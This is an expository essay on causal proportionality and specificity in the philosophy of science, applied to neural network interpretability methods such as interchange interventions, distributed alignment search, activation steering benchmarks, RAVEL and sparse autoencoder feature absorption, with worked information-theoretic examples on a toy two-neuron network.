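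The claim "scarlet caused the peck" is also ambiguous, since "not scarlet" covers both crimson and green. It is true under (M\*) but false under the stricter definition, which requires every intervention between the two values to have the same result. Woodward regards the definitions as alternative ways of tidying up causal language and doesn't think either is more correct.

### Building variables from their effects

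Causal feature learning turns the demand for unambiguous interventions into a rule for constructing variables. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona developed it for computer vision, where the raw data are pixels and the aim is to find what in an image causes some behaviour. The cause might be the red traffic light that makes a self-driving car stop. Their rule is to group together all and only the low-level states that have the same effect under intervention. Two states x1 and x2 belong to the same group exactly when

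p(y | do(x1)) = p(y | do(x2)) for every value y of the effect.

Here do(x1) is an intervention that puts the system in state x1, and p(y | do(x1)) is the probability of y after that intervention. Each group becomes one value of the new variable. For the pigeon, the rule sorts all the hues into red and not red. For the two-neuron network, it sorts the sixteen states into a group of six and a group of ten, which gives T. If the effect is the numerical score, the rule gives seven groups, one for each value of s.

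The rule groups together all and only the states that have the same effect. "Only" ensures that a state's group determines its effect, and "all" removes distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

Fang and Zhang argue that this is a more general form of Yablo's proportionality, one that covers effects that involve chance and variables with many values. They say a value of a variable has a determinate effect if every low-level state it covers gives the same probabilities for the effect. This corresponds to Yablo's "enough for", since red is enough for pecking if specifying the shade would not change the result. They count a variable as proportional if all its values have determinate effects and no coarser variable shares this property. The second condition corresponds to Yablo's "required by".

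Fang and Zhang also deal with Franklin-Hall's variable V, whose only values are scarlet and cyan. The original rule compares different ways of dividing up one whole space of states, so it doesn't apply to V, which covers just two colours. They count RED as coarser than V because scarlet is a kind of red and cyan is a kind of not-red. Since RED also has determinate effects, V isn't proportional.

They prefer the coarsest variable because claims about it are logically stronger. Suppose red and not-red each have a determinate effect on pecking, and the effects differ. Scarlet must then have the same effect as red, and cyan the same effect as not-red, so the effects of scarlet and cyan must differ too. The claim about RED therefore entails a corresponding claim for every finer version of the variable, such as one that contrasts crimson with amber. The reverse inference fails because a difference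 between scarlet and cyan doesn't determine what effect crimson will have, and merging values may produce a group with mixed effects.

This argument favors RED over G only for bare claims of the form "this variable causes that one". If the claim about G also includes the rule for which shades produce a peck, RED is simpler but no more informative.

Causal feature learning does not prevent lumping either. Suppose the low-level states specify both the colour of the target and whether someone is tickling the pigeon. The rule will group red targets with tickles, because both lead to pecking, and so produce a version of FULL. To keep them apart, a researcher has to choose a richer effect, such as whether the pigeon pecks with a blindfold on and whether it pecks without one.

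### Causal abstraction

Causal feature learning starts with low-level states and constructs a variable. Researchers who study neural networks more often start at the other end, by proposing a simple model of how the network does a task and testing whether the network fits it. The relation they are testing for is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it with two translations. One, called τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the simple model. The other, called ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every network intervention i that has a translation,

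τ(result of i in the network) = result of ω(i) in the simple model.

Screening off follows from this equation. Suppose two different interventions on the network both translate as "set s to 4". The right-hand side is then the same for both, so their results in the network must also have the same translation. Any lower-level difference between the two interventions therefore has no effect that the simple model can describe.

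In constructive abstraction, the most familiar kind of abstraction, each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level variables. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, discuss an example in which 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of supporters in each group and whether the total exceeds 49. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one because it doesn't matter which members of a group voted yes.

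Geiger and colleagues show that every translation of this kind amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups and then merging values. They connect the last step to Yablo's pigeon, since merging values determines how fine-grained the variable is. To get T from the two-neuron layer, we merge h1 and h2 into a pair and then merge the pair's sixteen values into two.

### Testing an abstraction by swapping activations

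Stanford AI Lab explains the usual test with a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S1, and then adds the third. A researcher suspects that a part of the hidden layer, L3, carries S1. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the simple model on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4 and the output is 9.
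2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. S1 is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set S1 to 9, the value from the source. The output is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the source input and store the activation of L3.
5. Run the network on the base input, replace L3's activation with the stored one, and check whether the output is 14.

The swap would give 12 if L3 carried only the first number and 10 if it carried only the third. If L3 had no influence, the output would stay at 9.

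One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network and the simple model give the same output. Some of these swaps test screening off directly. The input [2, 7, 1] also makes S1 equal to 9, though L3's activation may differ from its activation for [4, 5, 6]. If L3 carries S1 and nothing else that affects the output, inserting either activation into the base run must give 14.

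If the base and the source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score lower on swaps. The network may be doing the task in some other way, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong part of the network.

The score also needs a baseline. Take the two-neuron network and a simple model in which the answer depends on T alone. Suppose inputs produce all sixteen states equally often, giving 256 possible pairs of base and source.

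| Part of the layer swapped | Swaps with the answer the simple model predicts |
|---|---|
| nothing | 136 of 256 (53%) |
| h1 | 176 of 256 (69%) |
| h1 and h2 | 256 of 256 (100%) |

Swapping nothing scores 53% because the base and the source often have the same answer. The score for h1 is higher because h1 is a cause of the answer, but it is well below 100% because h2 also affects the answer.

### Learning which subspace to swap

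Swapping whole neurons works only if the network stores the variable in neurons dedicated to it. Geiger and colleagues give a small example of a network that doesn't. Two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed into two neurons, and the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The weights into these neurons rotate the pair of inputs by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of both.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping in only the first input would make the network compute with (1, 1) and output 1. Swapping the first neuron instead brings in a mixture of both source inputs, and the output stays at 0. A distributed interchange intervention solves this by rotating the activations back by 20°, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating the result forward again. The output is then 1.

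In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and a layer may have thousands of dimensions. The Stanford AI Lab describes the set of possible alignments as astronomically large and reports using probes, among other tools, to find likely ones. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation instead. A program swaps some of the rotated coordinates between pairs of inputs, compares the network's outputs with the simple model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, without changing the network's weights. After training, the swapped coordinates span the subspace that the researcher identifies with the high-level variable.

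In the two-neuron layer, such a search could find the direction s. Swapping s while keeping the difference h1 − h2 fixed scores 100%, the same as swapping the whole layer, but locates the variable more precisely. A search with this much freedom can also find a subspace that scores well even though the network doesn't normally use it.

Distributed alignment search still requires someone to supply the simple model. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the model as well, an aim they trace to causal feature learning. They assume a few hidden factors account for all the causal connections among the low-level variables. To make the factors identifiable, they also assume each factor has some low-level causes and effects it shares with no other factor. They test the method on simulated systems with known answers and on a network trained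 to do arithmetic.

### What swaps leave untested

Screening off covers every lower-level variation consistent with the value of X, but an interchange test can insert only activations that some input produces. Lorenz and Tull state that passing every interchange test amounts to constructive abstraction restricted to values that arise from the model's own inputs. Geiger and colleagues likewise leave the translation between levels undefined for values that no input produces.

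This restriction can hide a bad choice of variable. Suppose that inputs to the two-neuron network produce only the states (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Swapping the whole layer will then always make the answer match the source's, as it should if the layer carries T. But the result fits equally well with the hypothesis that the relevant variable is "h1 is at least 2", which is true in exactly the states that give the answer "yes", (2, 2) and (3, 3). This variable does not screen off the rest of the layer, because in state (2, 0) h1 is 2 but the answer is "no". Swapping the whole layer would never produce that state.

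Swapping only part of a layer tests more, because it can create new combinations. Putting h1 from (2, 2) into a run in state (0, 0) produces (2, 0) and exposes the mistake. A distributed swap can take the layer further from normal operation. If the source is in (3, 3) and the base in (3, 0), swapping s and keeping the difference gives (4.5, 1.5), which isn't one of the layer's sixteen states.

It isn't obvious that researchers should test every possible activation, because extreme values may make later layers behave in ways unrelated to how the network normally works. To explain what a network does on a familiar range of inputs, it may be enough to show that a variable screens off the states those inputs produce. This would not be enough to predict what happens when somebody adds a large vector to the activations, or when an unfamiliar input produces a new combination of activations.

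### When screening off is only approximate

Exact screening off is hard to achieve. If the explanandum is a language model's exact output probabilities, the rule of causal feature learning could put nearly every activation vector in a group of its own. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions. In one, finer detail matters only at rare values. For example, almost every arrangement of a gas's molecules consistent with its temperature, pressure and volume leads to the same large-scale behaviour, and the exceptions have a total probability of zero. In another, finer detail makes no difference within a wide range of values that includes the most likely ones.

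In both cases, Woodward thinks scientists are usually justified in citing the coarse variable alone. The decision depends partly on practical considerations, since a small exception may not justify a more complicated model. But how small or rare the exceptions are is a fact about the system and doesn't depend on what anyone finds convenient.

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, suggests handling exceptions to screening off by stating background conditions that exclude them. If a gene protected smokers from cancer, smoking wouldn't screen off a person's genetic details in the whole population, but it might do so among people without the gene. Chance outcomes don't count as exceptions, so screening off is exact if finer details never alter a smoker's probability of cancer, even though many smokers never develop the disease. Robertson adds that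 the precision needed depends on the purpose, so "smoking causes cancer" may be good enough for public health policy but not for treating an individual.

The same approach helps in interpreting an interchange intervention accuracy such as 95%. If all the failures involve very long prompts, the researcher can limit the claim to shorter ones, and screening off may be exact within that limit. If the failures follow no known pattern, some lower-level detail still matters, but nobody yet knows when. The average is the same in both cases, so the researcher has to examine the failures. Geiger and colleagues treat the average as only one way to grade an abstraction. They mention a proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern to use the largest discrepancy instead, which would register a serious failure however rare.

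When lower-level detail does make a further difference, the better explanation may combine levels. Woodward finds it plausible that neurobiological variables affect many psychological outcomes even when the psychological variables are held fixed. If so, an explanation that cites both kinds of variable is better than a purely psychological one. Similarly, if one direction accounts for a network's answers except when a particular neuron is highly active, an explanation can cite both.

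## Specificity: fine control and one cause for one effect

A radio has a power switch and a tuning dial, and both are causes of what a listener hears. The switch selects between silence and whatever station the dial is set to. With the power on, the dial selects among many stations. Proportionality doesn't account for this difference, because "on or off" may completely describe what the switch does, and no better choice of variable would give the switch the dial's fine control.

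Woodward calls the dial's advantage specificity, and he uses the same word for a match between one cause and one effect. Smoking and lung cancer lack such a match, because smoking causes many other diseases and lung cancer has other causes, such as asbestos. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, criticises a discussion of specificity that overlooked the one-to-one sense. A cause can allow fine control without having only one effect. For example, a radio dial that also dimmed the lights would still control the sound finely.

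### Dials and switches

The philosopher David Lewis called fine control "influence". On his account, an event C influences an event E if C could have differed in a substantial range of not-too-distant ways, and E would have differed along with it in at least some of them. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, explains how Woodward adapted the idea. Woodward replaced events with variables and dropped the restriction to small changes. His condition, INF, asks for a mapping from values of C to values of E that holds under interventions and meets these demands:

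- Many values of C each lead to a single value of E.
- Not too many values of C lead to the same value of E.
- Most values of E result from some value of C.
- The time and place of E depend in a similar way on the time and place of C.

A relation satisfies INF to a greater degree when it links more values and when the mapping is closer to one-to-one. In Bourrat's version of the radio example, each of the dial's eight positions selects a different station, so the dial can produce eight of the nine possible outcomes (the ninth is silence). The switch can produce only two outcomes for any given position of the dial.

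The two-neuron network has its own dials and switches. Suppose the final unit reports the score, which runs from 0 to 6.

| Variable | Settings | Scores it can produce | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, with h2 held at 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 | one-to-one, but three scores are out of reach |
| (h1, h2) | 16 | 0 to 6 | several settings share a score |
| s | 7 | 0 to 6 | one-to-one |
| T | 2 | 0 to 6 | neither setting fixes the score |

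The sum s is ideally specific, while T does not allow fine control. But if the effect is the yes/no answer, no variable can produce more than two results, so fine control is impossible. Specificity therefore depends on the effect being explained, as proportionality does.

### DNA and the rest of the cell

Fine control matters most when an effect has many necessary causes. To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA. In animals and plants, splicing agents then cut sections out of the RNA. The cell uses the RNA as a template for a chain of amino acids, with each triplet of bases specifying one amino acid. The process needs the DNA, the copying enzyme, the splicing agents and much else. Some philosophers and biologists therefore hold that genes have no special causal role, a view known as the causal parity thesis.

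One can reply by appealing to specificity, while accepting that the other factors are also causes. Changing a base in the DNA changes the matching base in the RNA, so the two sequences correspond one-to-one. The step from RNA to protein is slightly less specific, because several triplets can specify the same amino acid. The copying enzyme is more like the radio's power switch. Without it there is no RNA, but changing its amount does not select one sequence over another.

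Splicing agents fall in between. Weber notes that splicing can yield several hundred different proteins from some genes, far fewer than changes to the DNA could yield. A coding region of only 300 bases has about 10^180 possible sequences. He suggests that causes in a cell lie along a continuum of specificity, with no sharp line between molecules that carry information and those that don't.

Yet Weber doubts that INF justifies ranking DNA and messenger RNA highest. Transfer RNA molecules carry amino acids to the growing protein, and each kind fits particular triplets. If an experimenter kept the messenger RNA fixed and changed which amino acid each kind carried, the cell would make a different protein. To produce every possible sequence of a given length, the experimenter might have to keep exchanging these molecules as the protein grew. That would be extremely laborious, but INF concerns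 hypothetical interventions, including laborious ones. By this standard, transfer RNA is about as specific as messenger RNA.

One response, based on work by Ken Waters, is to count only causes that actually vary. The genetic code hardly varies among living things, so transfer RNA would not count. But biologists give genes the same role in immature red blood cells as anywhere else, although these cells make only haemoglobin, so neither the genes in use nor the proteins vary. Weber instead considers only biologically normal interventions, which are those that natural processes such as mutation could bring about and that the organism or cell could survive. A mutation in one gene often meets both conditions, but rewriting the genetic code would alter nearly every protein at once, which few cells would survive.

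Interventions on networks need a similar restriction. A researcher who may set a layer's activations to any values can probably produce a wide range of outputs through neurons that normally play little part in the task. The closest counterpart to a biologically normal intervention is one that uses activations the network produces on real inputs, as an interchange intervention does. A ranking of variables by specificity means little unless the researcher states which values of each variable count.

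### Control without fine control

Ross's *Causal Explanation in Biology* also ties explanation to control, but doesn't make fine control one of its standards. On her account, biologists explain an outcome by citing its "control elements", causes that must at least meet the interventionist condition for that outcome. Better causes give control that is fast enough for the purpose, strong (they make the outcome much more probable) and stable. An explanation also improves when it adds intermediate causes, which provide further places to intervene.

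A diet without vitamin C is a good explanatory cause of scurvy by these standards, and it works much like a switch. Ross says her list of ideals is incomplete, so she need not reject specificity. Still, the scurvy case suggests that fine control matters only when what is being explained comes in many versions or degrees. A good explanation of why a disease is present or absent may need only a reliable switch.

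Her requirement that a cause control the exact outcome of interest also excludes many necessary conditions. Oxygen is necessary for measles because a patient needs it to live, but changing the oxygen supply doesn't control whether a living patient has measles, which is the outcome to be explained.

Ablating a whole layer can resemble removing the oxygen. Suppose a language model answers a question in French, and setting one layer's activations to zero turns the answer into gibberish. The layer was necessary for the French answer, and the ablation had a large effect, but the ablation does not control whether the model answers in French or English. It also has only one setting, so it could not show fine control even if it affected only the language.

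### Steering by degrees

Steering can have as many settings as the researcher likes. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to a layer's activation vector h while the model is running:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ is the strength. A common way to find v is to take the difference between the average activations on texts that express some concept and on texts that don't. If v gives fine control, different strengths should produce different degrees of the concept in the output. If v is only a switch, nothing will change until λ passes some threshold, and further increases will have no effect.

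*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known large comparison of steering methods. It tested 500 concepts in each of two layers of two Gemma models, open language models from Google. For each concept, it used ten ordinary instructions and 14 steering strengths. Another language model rated every response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

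As steering strength increased, the average instruction score fell for every method. The average concept score rose steadily in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell. Steering therefore appears to allow graded control within a limited range of strengths, beyond which it damages the response.

These averages do not establish that the directions give fine control. The average over many prompts would rise smoothly even if each response jumped from no trace of the concept to a full treatment of it, provided the jump came at a different strength for each prompt. To show fine control, a researcher would have to hold the prompt fixed and find that successive strengths produced distinguishable degrees of the concept in usable text. A three-point rating is also rather coarse for this purpose.

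### Detecting a concept and controlling it

For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The comparison therefore rewards a method for having one good setting with few side effects, not for working well across a range of settings. They also tested how well each method detected a concept in text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

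| Method | Detecting the concept (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining through a few added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
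| Direction from a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best. Steering with features worked less well than steering with the difference between averages, which takes only a subtraction to compute. A variable can track a concept closely and still give little control over it. The probe's direction, for example, was among the best for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing features with labelled examples made them much better for detection but no better for steering.

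Wu and colleagues caution that the features scored poorly partly because of their labels. An automatic process wrote the labels and tended to pick out particular words and miss more abstract themes, so a feature might reliably control something other than what its label described.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up this possibility. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs that passed their filters. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They also filtered the features by a measure of their effect on the model's output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference.

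This result shows that some features control what their labels describe, which the AxBench averages had hidden. It doesn't show that a typical feature does, because the method selects the best matches from a very large set. The tags may also be easier concepts, since prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and see it as mainly useful in research, for confirming what a feature's label should be.

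Other work makes it less clear that one feature is the right unit to steer with. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests steering vectors built from 100 to 1,500 features at once. If such a vector gives good control, that control comes from a direction that many features jointly define, and no single feature need control the concept well. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and aren't ordered from broad to fine. AxBench therefore leaves open whether steering towards a broad concept gives predictable control over the narrower ones under it.

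### Side effects and RAVEL

In epidemiology, Bradford Hill treated specificity as evidence of causation, arguing that an association between a risk factor and only one or a few diseases is strong evidence that the factor is a cause. Prominent epidemiologists dismissed this as relying on the outdated idea that each disease has one cause, but Blanchard (2022), in *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, defends a useful role for it. Researchers who intervene on neural networks have less need of such evidence, because the intervention itself shows that the variable has an effect, but they still need to find out what else the variable affects.

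Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test for this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. The researcher proposes a subspace for one attribute, such as the continent, and tests it with interchange interventions:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and store the part of the activations that lies in the subspace.
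2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the same part with the stored one, and check whether the answer changes from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same replacement for "People in Paris speak", and check that the answer is still French.

The Cause score is the proportion of swaps that change the target attribute to the new value, and the Iso score is the proportion that leave the other attributes unchanged. RAVEL's overall score is the average of the two. The Cause score also provides some evidence of fine control. The cities in the dataset belong to 158 countries, so a subspace that transfers the right country from many different cities can be set to many values.

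Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and used only prompts that it usually answered correctly. The table gives results for cities that were not in the methods' training data.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| The same search, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

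An intervention that did nothing would score close to 50%, since it would never change the target and almost never disturb anything else. The sparse autoencoder scores barely above this level for cities, and its average over all five kinds of entity is slightly below it, at 48.6%. Much of its high Iso score is thus due to how rarely its interventions change anything. This particular autoencoder may also have been a poor one. It reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and any error passes into the rest of the computation.

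Swapping the entire activation vector, without trying to single out an attribute, scored 40.5% across the five kinds of entity, which is worse than making no swap. The best method also did poorly on verbs it had not seen, with an Iso score of 90.2% but a Cause score of only 8.8%. A method must do well on both scores for its variable to count as specific.

### Features that split and features that absorb

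A sparse autoencoder is supposed to provide one feature for each concept, but it can fail in two well-known ways. One is feature splitting, in which a larger set of learned features has several narrow features in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. No single feature then controls the general concept, as with the earlier hypothetical features for French recipes and French news.

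*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a less visible failure. A feature may seem to stand for words that begin with S, yet stay inactive on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" is active instead and also carries the information about the first letter, so it has absorbed part of the general feature.

Absorption arises because training penalises using many features at once. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of a direction a, for words that begin with S, and a direction b, for that particular word. An autoencoder can rebuild the vector from two features, with directions a and b, or from one feature whose direction is a + b. Both reproduce the vector exactly, but training favours the second because it uses fewer active features. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

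After absorption, neither feature matches a single effect one-to-one. Switching off the feature for S leaves the first letter of "short" intact, so the feature controls less than its label implies. The feature for "short" controls more than its label implies, because switching it off removes the first letter along with the word's identity. An experimenter who tested the S feature only on words where it was active would miss the first problem.

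### A fault of the variable or a fact about the network

In the absorption example, specificity is low because of the variables used. The layer has a direction for the letter S in every relevant word, including "short", but the autoencoder divides it up badly. Using that direction as the variable would restore the match between one cause and one effect.

Trying another variable on the same network is therefore the natural way to find where the side effects come from. When Huang and colleagues trained distributed alignment search to leave other attributes alone, the Iso score for cities rose from 51.3% to 89.8%. The network was the same throughout, so most of the side effects had come from the choice of subspace. However, the Cause score fell from 73.0% to 57.1%.

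All five methods that used labelled data had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The network probably does link these attributes, at least where the researchers looked. They intervened only at the last piece of the city's name, and a variable that separates the attributes better could exist elsewhere or be spread over several places. Location clearly matters, since the Iso score for the country subspace rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

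A method can also fail to separate two variables because of the data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those changes cannot find separate variables for them, even if the network has separate ones. They propose finding or creating cases in which one changes without the other.

Even when one cause really does have many effects, the explanation isn't always defective. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that had come to treat Paris as a Japanese city ought to place it in Asia. RAVEL would count that change as a failure to isolate the country. Whether it is a failure depends on whether we are explaining how the network stores separate facts or how it infers one from another.

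Weber, in *Coherent Causal Control*, describes a biological case in which the reason to cite a cause is that it has many effects. Insulin makes organs take up glucose, promotes the production of fatty acids and inhibits their breakdown. These effects fit together because they all help the body store energy after a meal. If insulin promoted both the production and the breakdown of fatty acids, it would have just as many effects but would not coordinate anything. Weber thinks neither specificity nor proportionality captures this kind of control.

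A direction that makes a language model answer in French could be a single cause of several coordinated effects. It would change the vocabulary, spelling and word order together, and an explanation that gave each its own variable would omit what coordinates them. If the same direction also made the model worse at arithmetic, that effect would not help produce French. A researcher could then look for a nearby direction that changes the language without affecting arithmetic.

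## Measuring proportionality and specificity, with a worked example

Proportionality and specificity both come in degrees, and several philosophers have tried to measure them with information theory, by calculating how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The two-neuron network is small enough that a reader can check every figure by hand.

### Entropy and information under intervention

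The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), then

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. If all sixteen states of the layer are equally likely, the network's answer is "yes" with probability 6/16, and the entropy of the answer is 0.954 bits.

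The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know X. Subtracting it from H(Y) gives the mutual information between X and Y, which is the uncertainty that knowing X removes.

Ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. Suppose inputs produce only the states (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), equally often. Then h1 predicts the answer perfectly, and their mutual information is 1 bit. But much of that information comes from the correlation between h1 and h2. If a researcher sets h1 at random and leaves h2 alone, the value of h1 gives only 0.299 bits about the answer.

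For this reason Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, use mutual information under intervention:

I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

The hat means that interventions set the values of X. Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is well defined only given a probability distribution over the cause's values. Much of the later dispute about levels depends on which distribution to use.

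Assume all sixteen states are equally likely. When h1 is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the chance of "yes" is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the entropy of the answer is 0, 0.811, 1 or 0.811 bits. These entropies average 0.6556 bits. Subtracting this average from the answer's overall entropy of 0.9544 bits shows that h1 carries 0.2988 bits of information about the answer. The pair (h1, h2), the sum s and the threshold variable T each determine the answer, so each carries the full 0.9544 bits.

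### Three ways of scaling the information

The unscaled figure reflects the advantage of a dial over a switch. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares a light switch with a dial that has 256 positions, each giving a different brightness. The switch carries 1 bit about its bulb and the dial carries 8. The unscaled figure doesn't show that both match their effects perfectly.

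Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, therefore divide the information by three different entropies:

- I / H(Y) is the specificity of the cause, the share of the uncertainty about the effect that setting the cause removes.
- I / H(X̂) is the specificity of the effect, the share of the uncertainty about the cause that seeing the effect would remove.
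- I / H(Y, X̂) is proportionality. The divisor is the entropy of cause and effect taken together, and the ratio reaches 1 only when their values match one-to-one.

The last measure follows Woodward's original condition (P). A cause can score below 1 because it leaves the effect uncertain, which violates clause (a), or because it has values that make no difference to the effect, which violates clause (b). In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat had proposed adding these two shortfalls to measure how far a relation is from one-to-one. Gebharter and Eronen show that his sum, divided by the joint entropy, equals 1 minus their measure of proportionality.

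For the yes/no answer, the results are:

| Variable | Own entropy (bits) | Information about the answer (bits) | Specificity of the cause | Specificity of the effect | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0.299 | 0.313 | 0.149 | 0.113 |
| (h1, h2) | 4 | 0.954 | 1 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| s | 2.656 | 0.954 | 1 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| T | 0.954 | 0.954 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the final unit reports the score instead, the order changes:

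| Variable | Information about the score (bits) | Specificity of the cause | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.656 | 0.247 | 0.164 |
| (h1, h2) | 2.656 | 1 | 0.664 |
| s | 2.656 | 1 | 1 |
| T | 0.954 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

T has the highest proportionality for the answer, but it ranks below both s and the pair for the score. A researcher who wants one variable to explain both outputs has a reason to choose s, although it is finer than the answer requires. Hitchcock makes this point in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* with a picture hook that holds up to 20 pounds. "Heavier than 20 pounds" is a proportional cause of a picture's fall, but the picture's weight in pounds also affects the cost of shipping it and whether he can lift it. He would rather have one variable for weight than a separate variable for each effect.

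Proportionality also depends on how precisely the researcher records the cause. Suppose each neuron's activation had one more binary digit that was random and had no effect on anything later. The entropy of the pair would rise from 4 bits to 6, and its proportionality for the answer would fall from 0.239 to 0.159. The specificity of the cause would stay at 1. Real activations have many digits, so a low proportionality score for a direction may mostly reflect how many bins the researcher sorted the activations into.

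### Why a coarse variable cannot carry more information

Philosophers who defend higher-level causes have often appealed to proportionality to show that these causes are autonomous, meaning that they have some causal power or explanatory value that their lower-level realizers lack. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality can't support this claim. In their model, a fine-grained variable X fixes the value of a coarse-grained variable A, just as the pair fixes T in the two-neuron network.

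They first ask whether coarse causes are more proportional than fine ones, and find no general answer. In one of their examples, X has four equally likely values, A merges these into two pairs, and the effect follows A exactly. A then has a proportionality of 1 and X has 0.5. If A instead merges the first three values and keeps the fourth separate, while the effect still follows the original pairs, A's proportionality drops to about 0.21. The coarse variable is then less proportional than the fine one because its grouping no longer matches the effect.

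A coarse cause is guaranteed to be at least as proportional as its realizers if all the realizers of any given value give the effect the same probability. The philosophers Menzies and List expect this condition to hold usually, but Gebharter and Eronen think it is fragile. For example, the guarantee no longer applies if a mental state leads to another with probability 0.7 under one neural realizer and 0.69 under a second.

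The fragility need not matter much. If those two realizers are equally likely, knowing which one occurred adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about the outcome. Gebharter and Eronen also give a case in which the condition fails and the coarse cause is still slightly more proportional. Their measure of the information X adds once we know A, I(Y; X̂ | Â), can also be used to grade approximate screening off. In the two-neuron network, the exact pair adds no information about the answer once we know s or T, 0.656 bits once we know h1, and 0.906 bits if we know only whether s is even.

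Their main objection applies even when the coarse cause is more proportional. A variable is more proportional when it has fewer idle values, as well as when it provides more information about the effect. The measure is symmetric, so swapping cause and effect would not change it, but causal power runs only from cause to effect. They therefore measure causal power by the specificity of the cause.

On that measure, a coarse variable can equal but never exceed a finer one that determines it, a rule known as the data processing inequality. The state of the pair determines T, so T cannot contain information about the answer that the pair lacks. The pair can contain information that T lacks, as in the table for the score, where T carries 0.954 bits and the pair carries 2.656.

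In one of their examples, the two measures diverge. X has four equally likely states, which give the effect probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. A merges the first two states into one and the last two into another.

| Variable | Proportionality | Specificity of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| X, four states | 0.069 | 0.195 |
| A, two groups | 0.085 | 0.158 |

A is more proportional than X because it has fewer values, but it hides the difference between 0.5 and 0.8. If explaining an effect means answering what-if questions about it, X gives the better explanation. Gebharter and Eronen infer from cases like this that proportionality is irrelevant to how much a cause explains in this sense.

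### How the result bears on (P\*)

Woodward's revised condition, (P\*), drops clause (b) and requires only a full and accurate account of the dependence. Gebharter and Eronen argue that he has thereby abandoned proportionality, since the condition now requires only that the cause be specific. The figures for the answer fit this reading, because (P\*) and the specificity column both rank the pair, s, and T equally and put h1 below them.

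In their commentary *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo describe a dial with ten positions, five of which turn a bulb on and five of which turn it off. They say that (P\*) makes the dial as good a cause variable as an ordinary switch, and they approve of this result. With all ten positions equally likely, the dial and the switch each have a specificity of 1, but the dial's proportionality is only 0.301.

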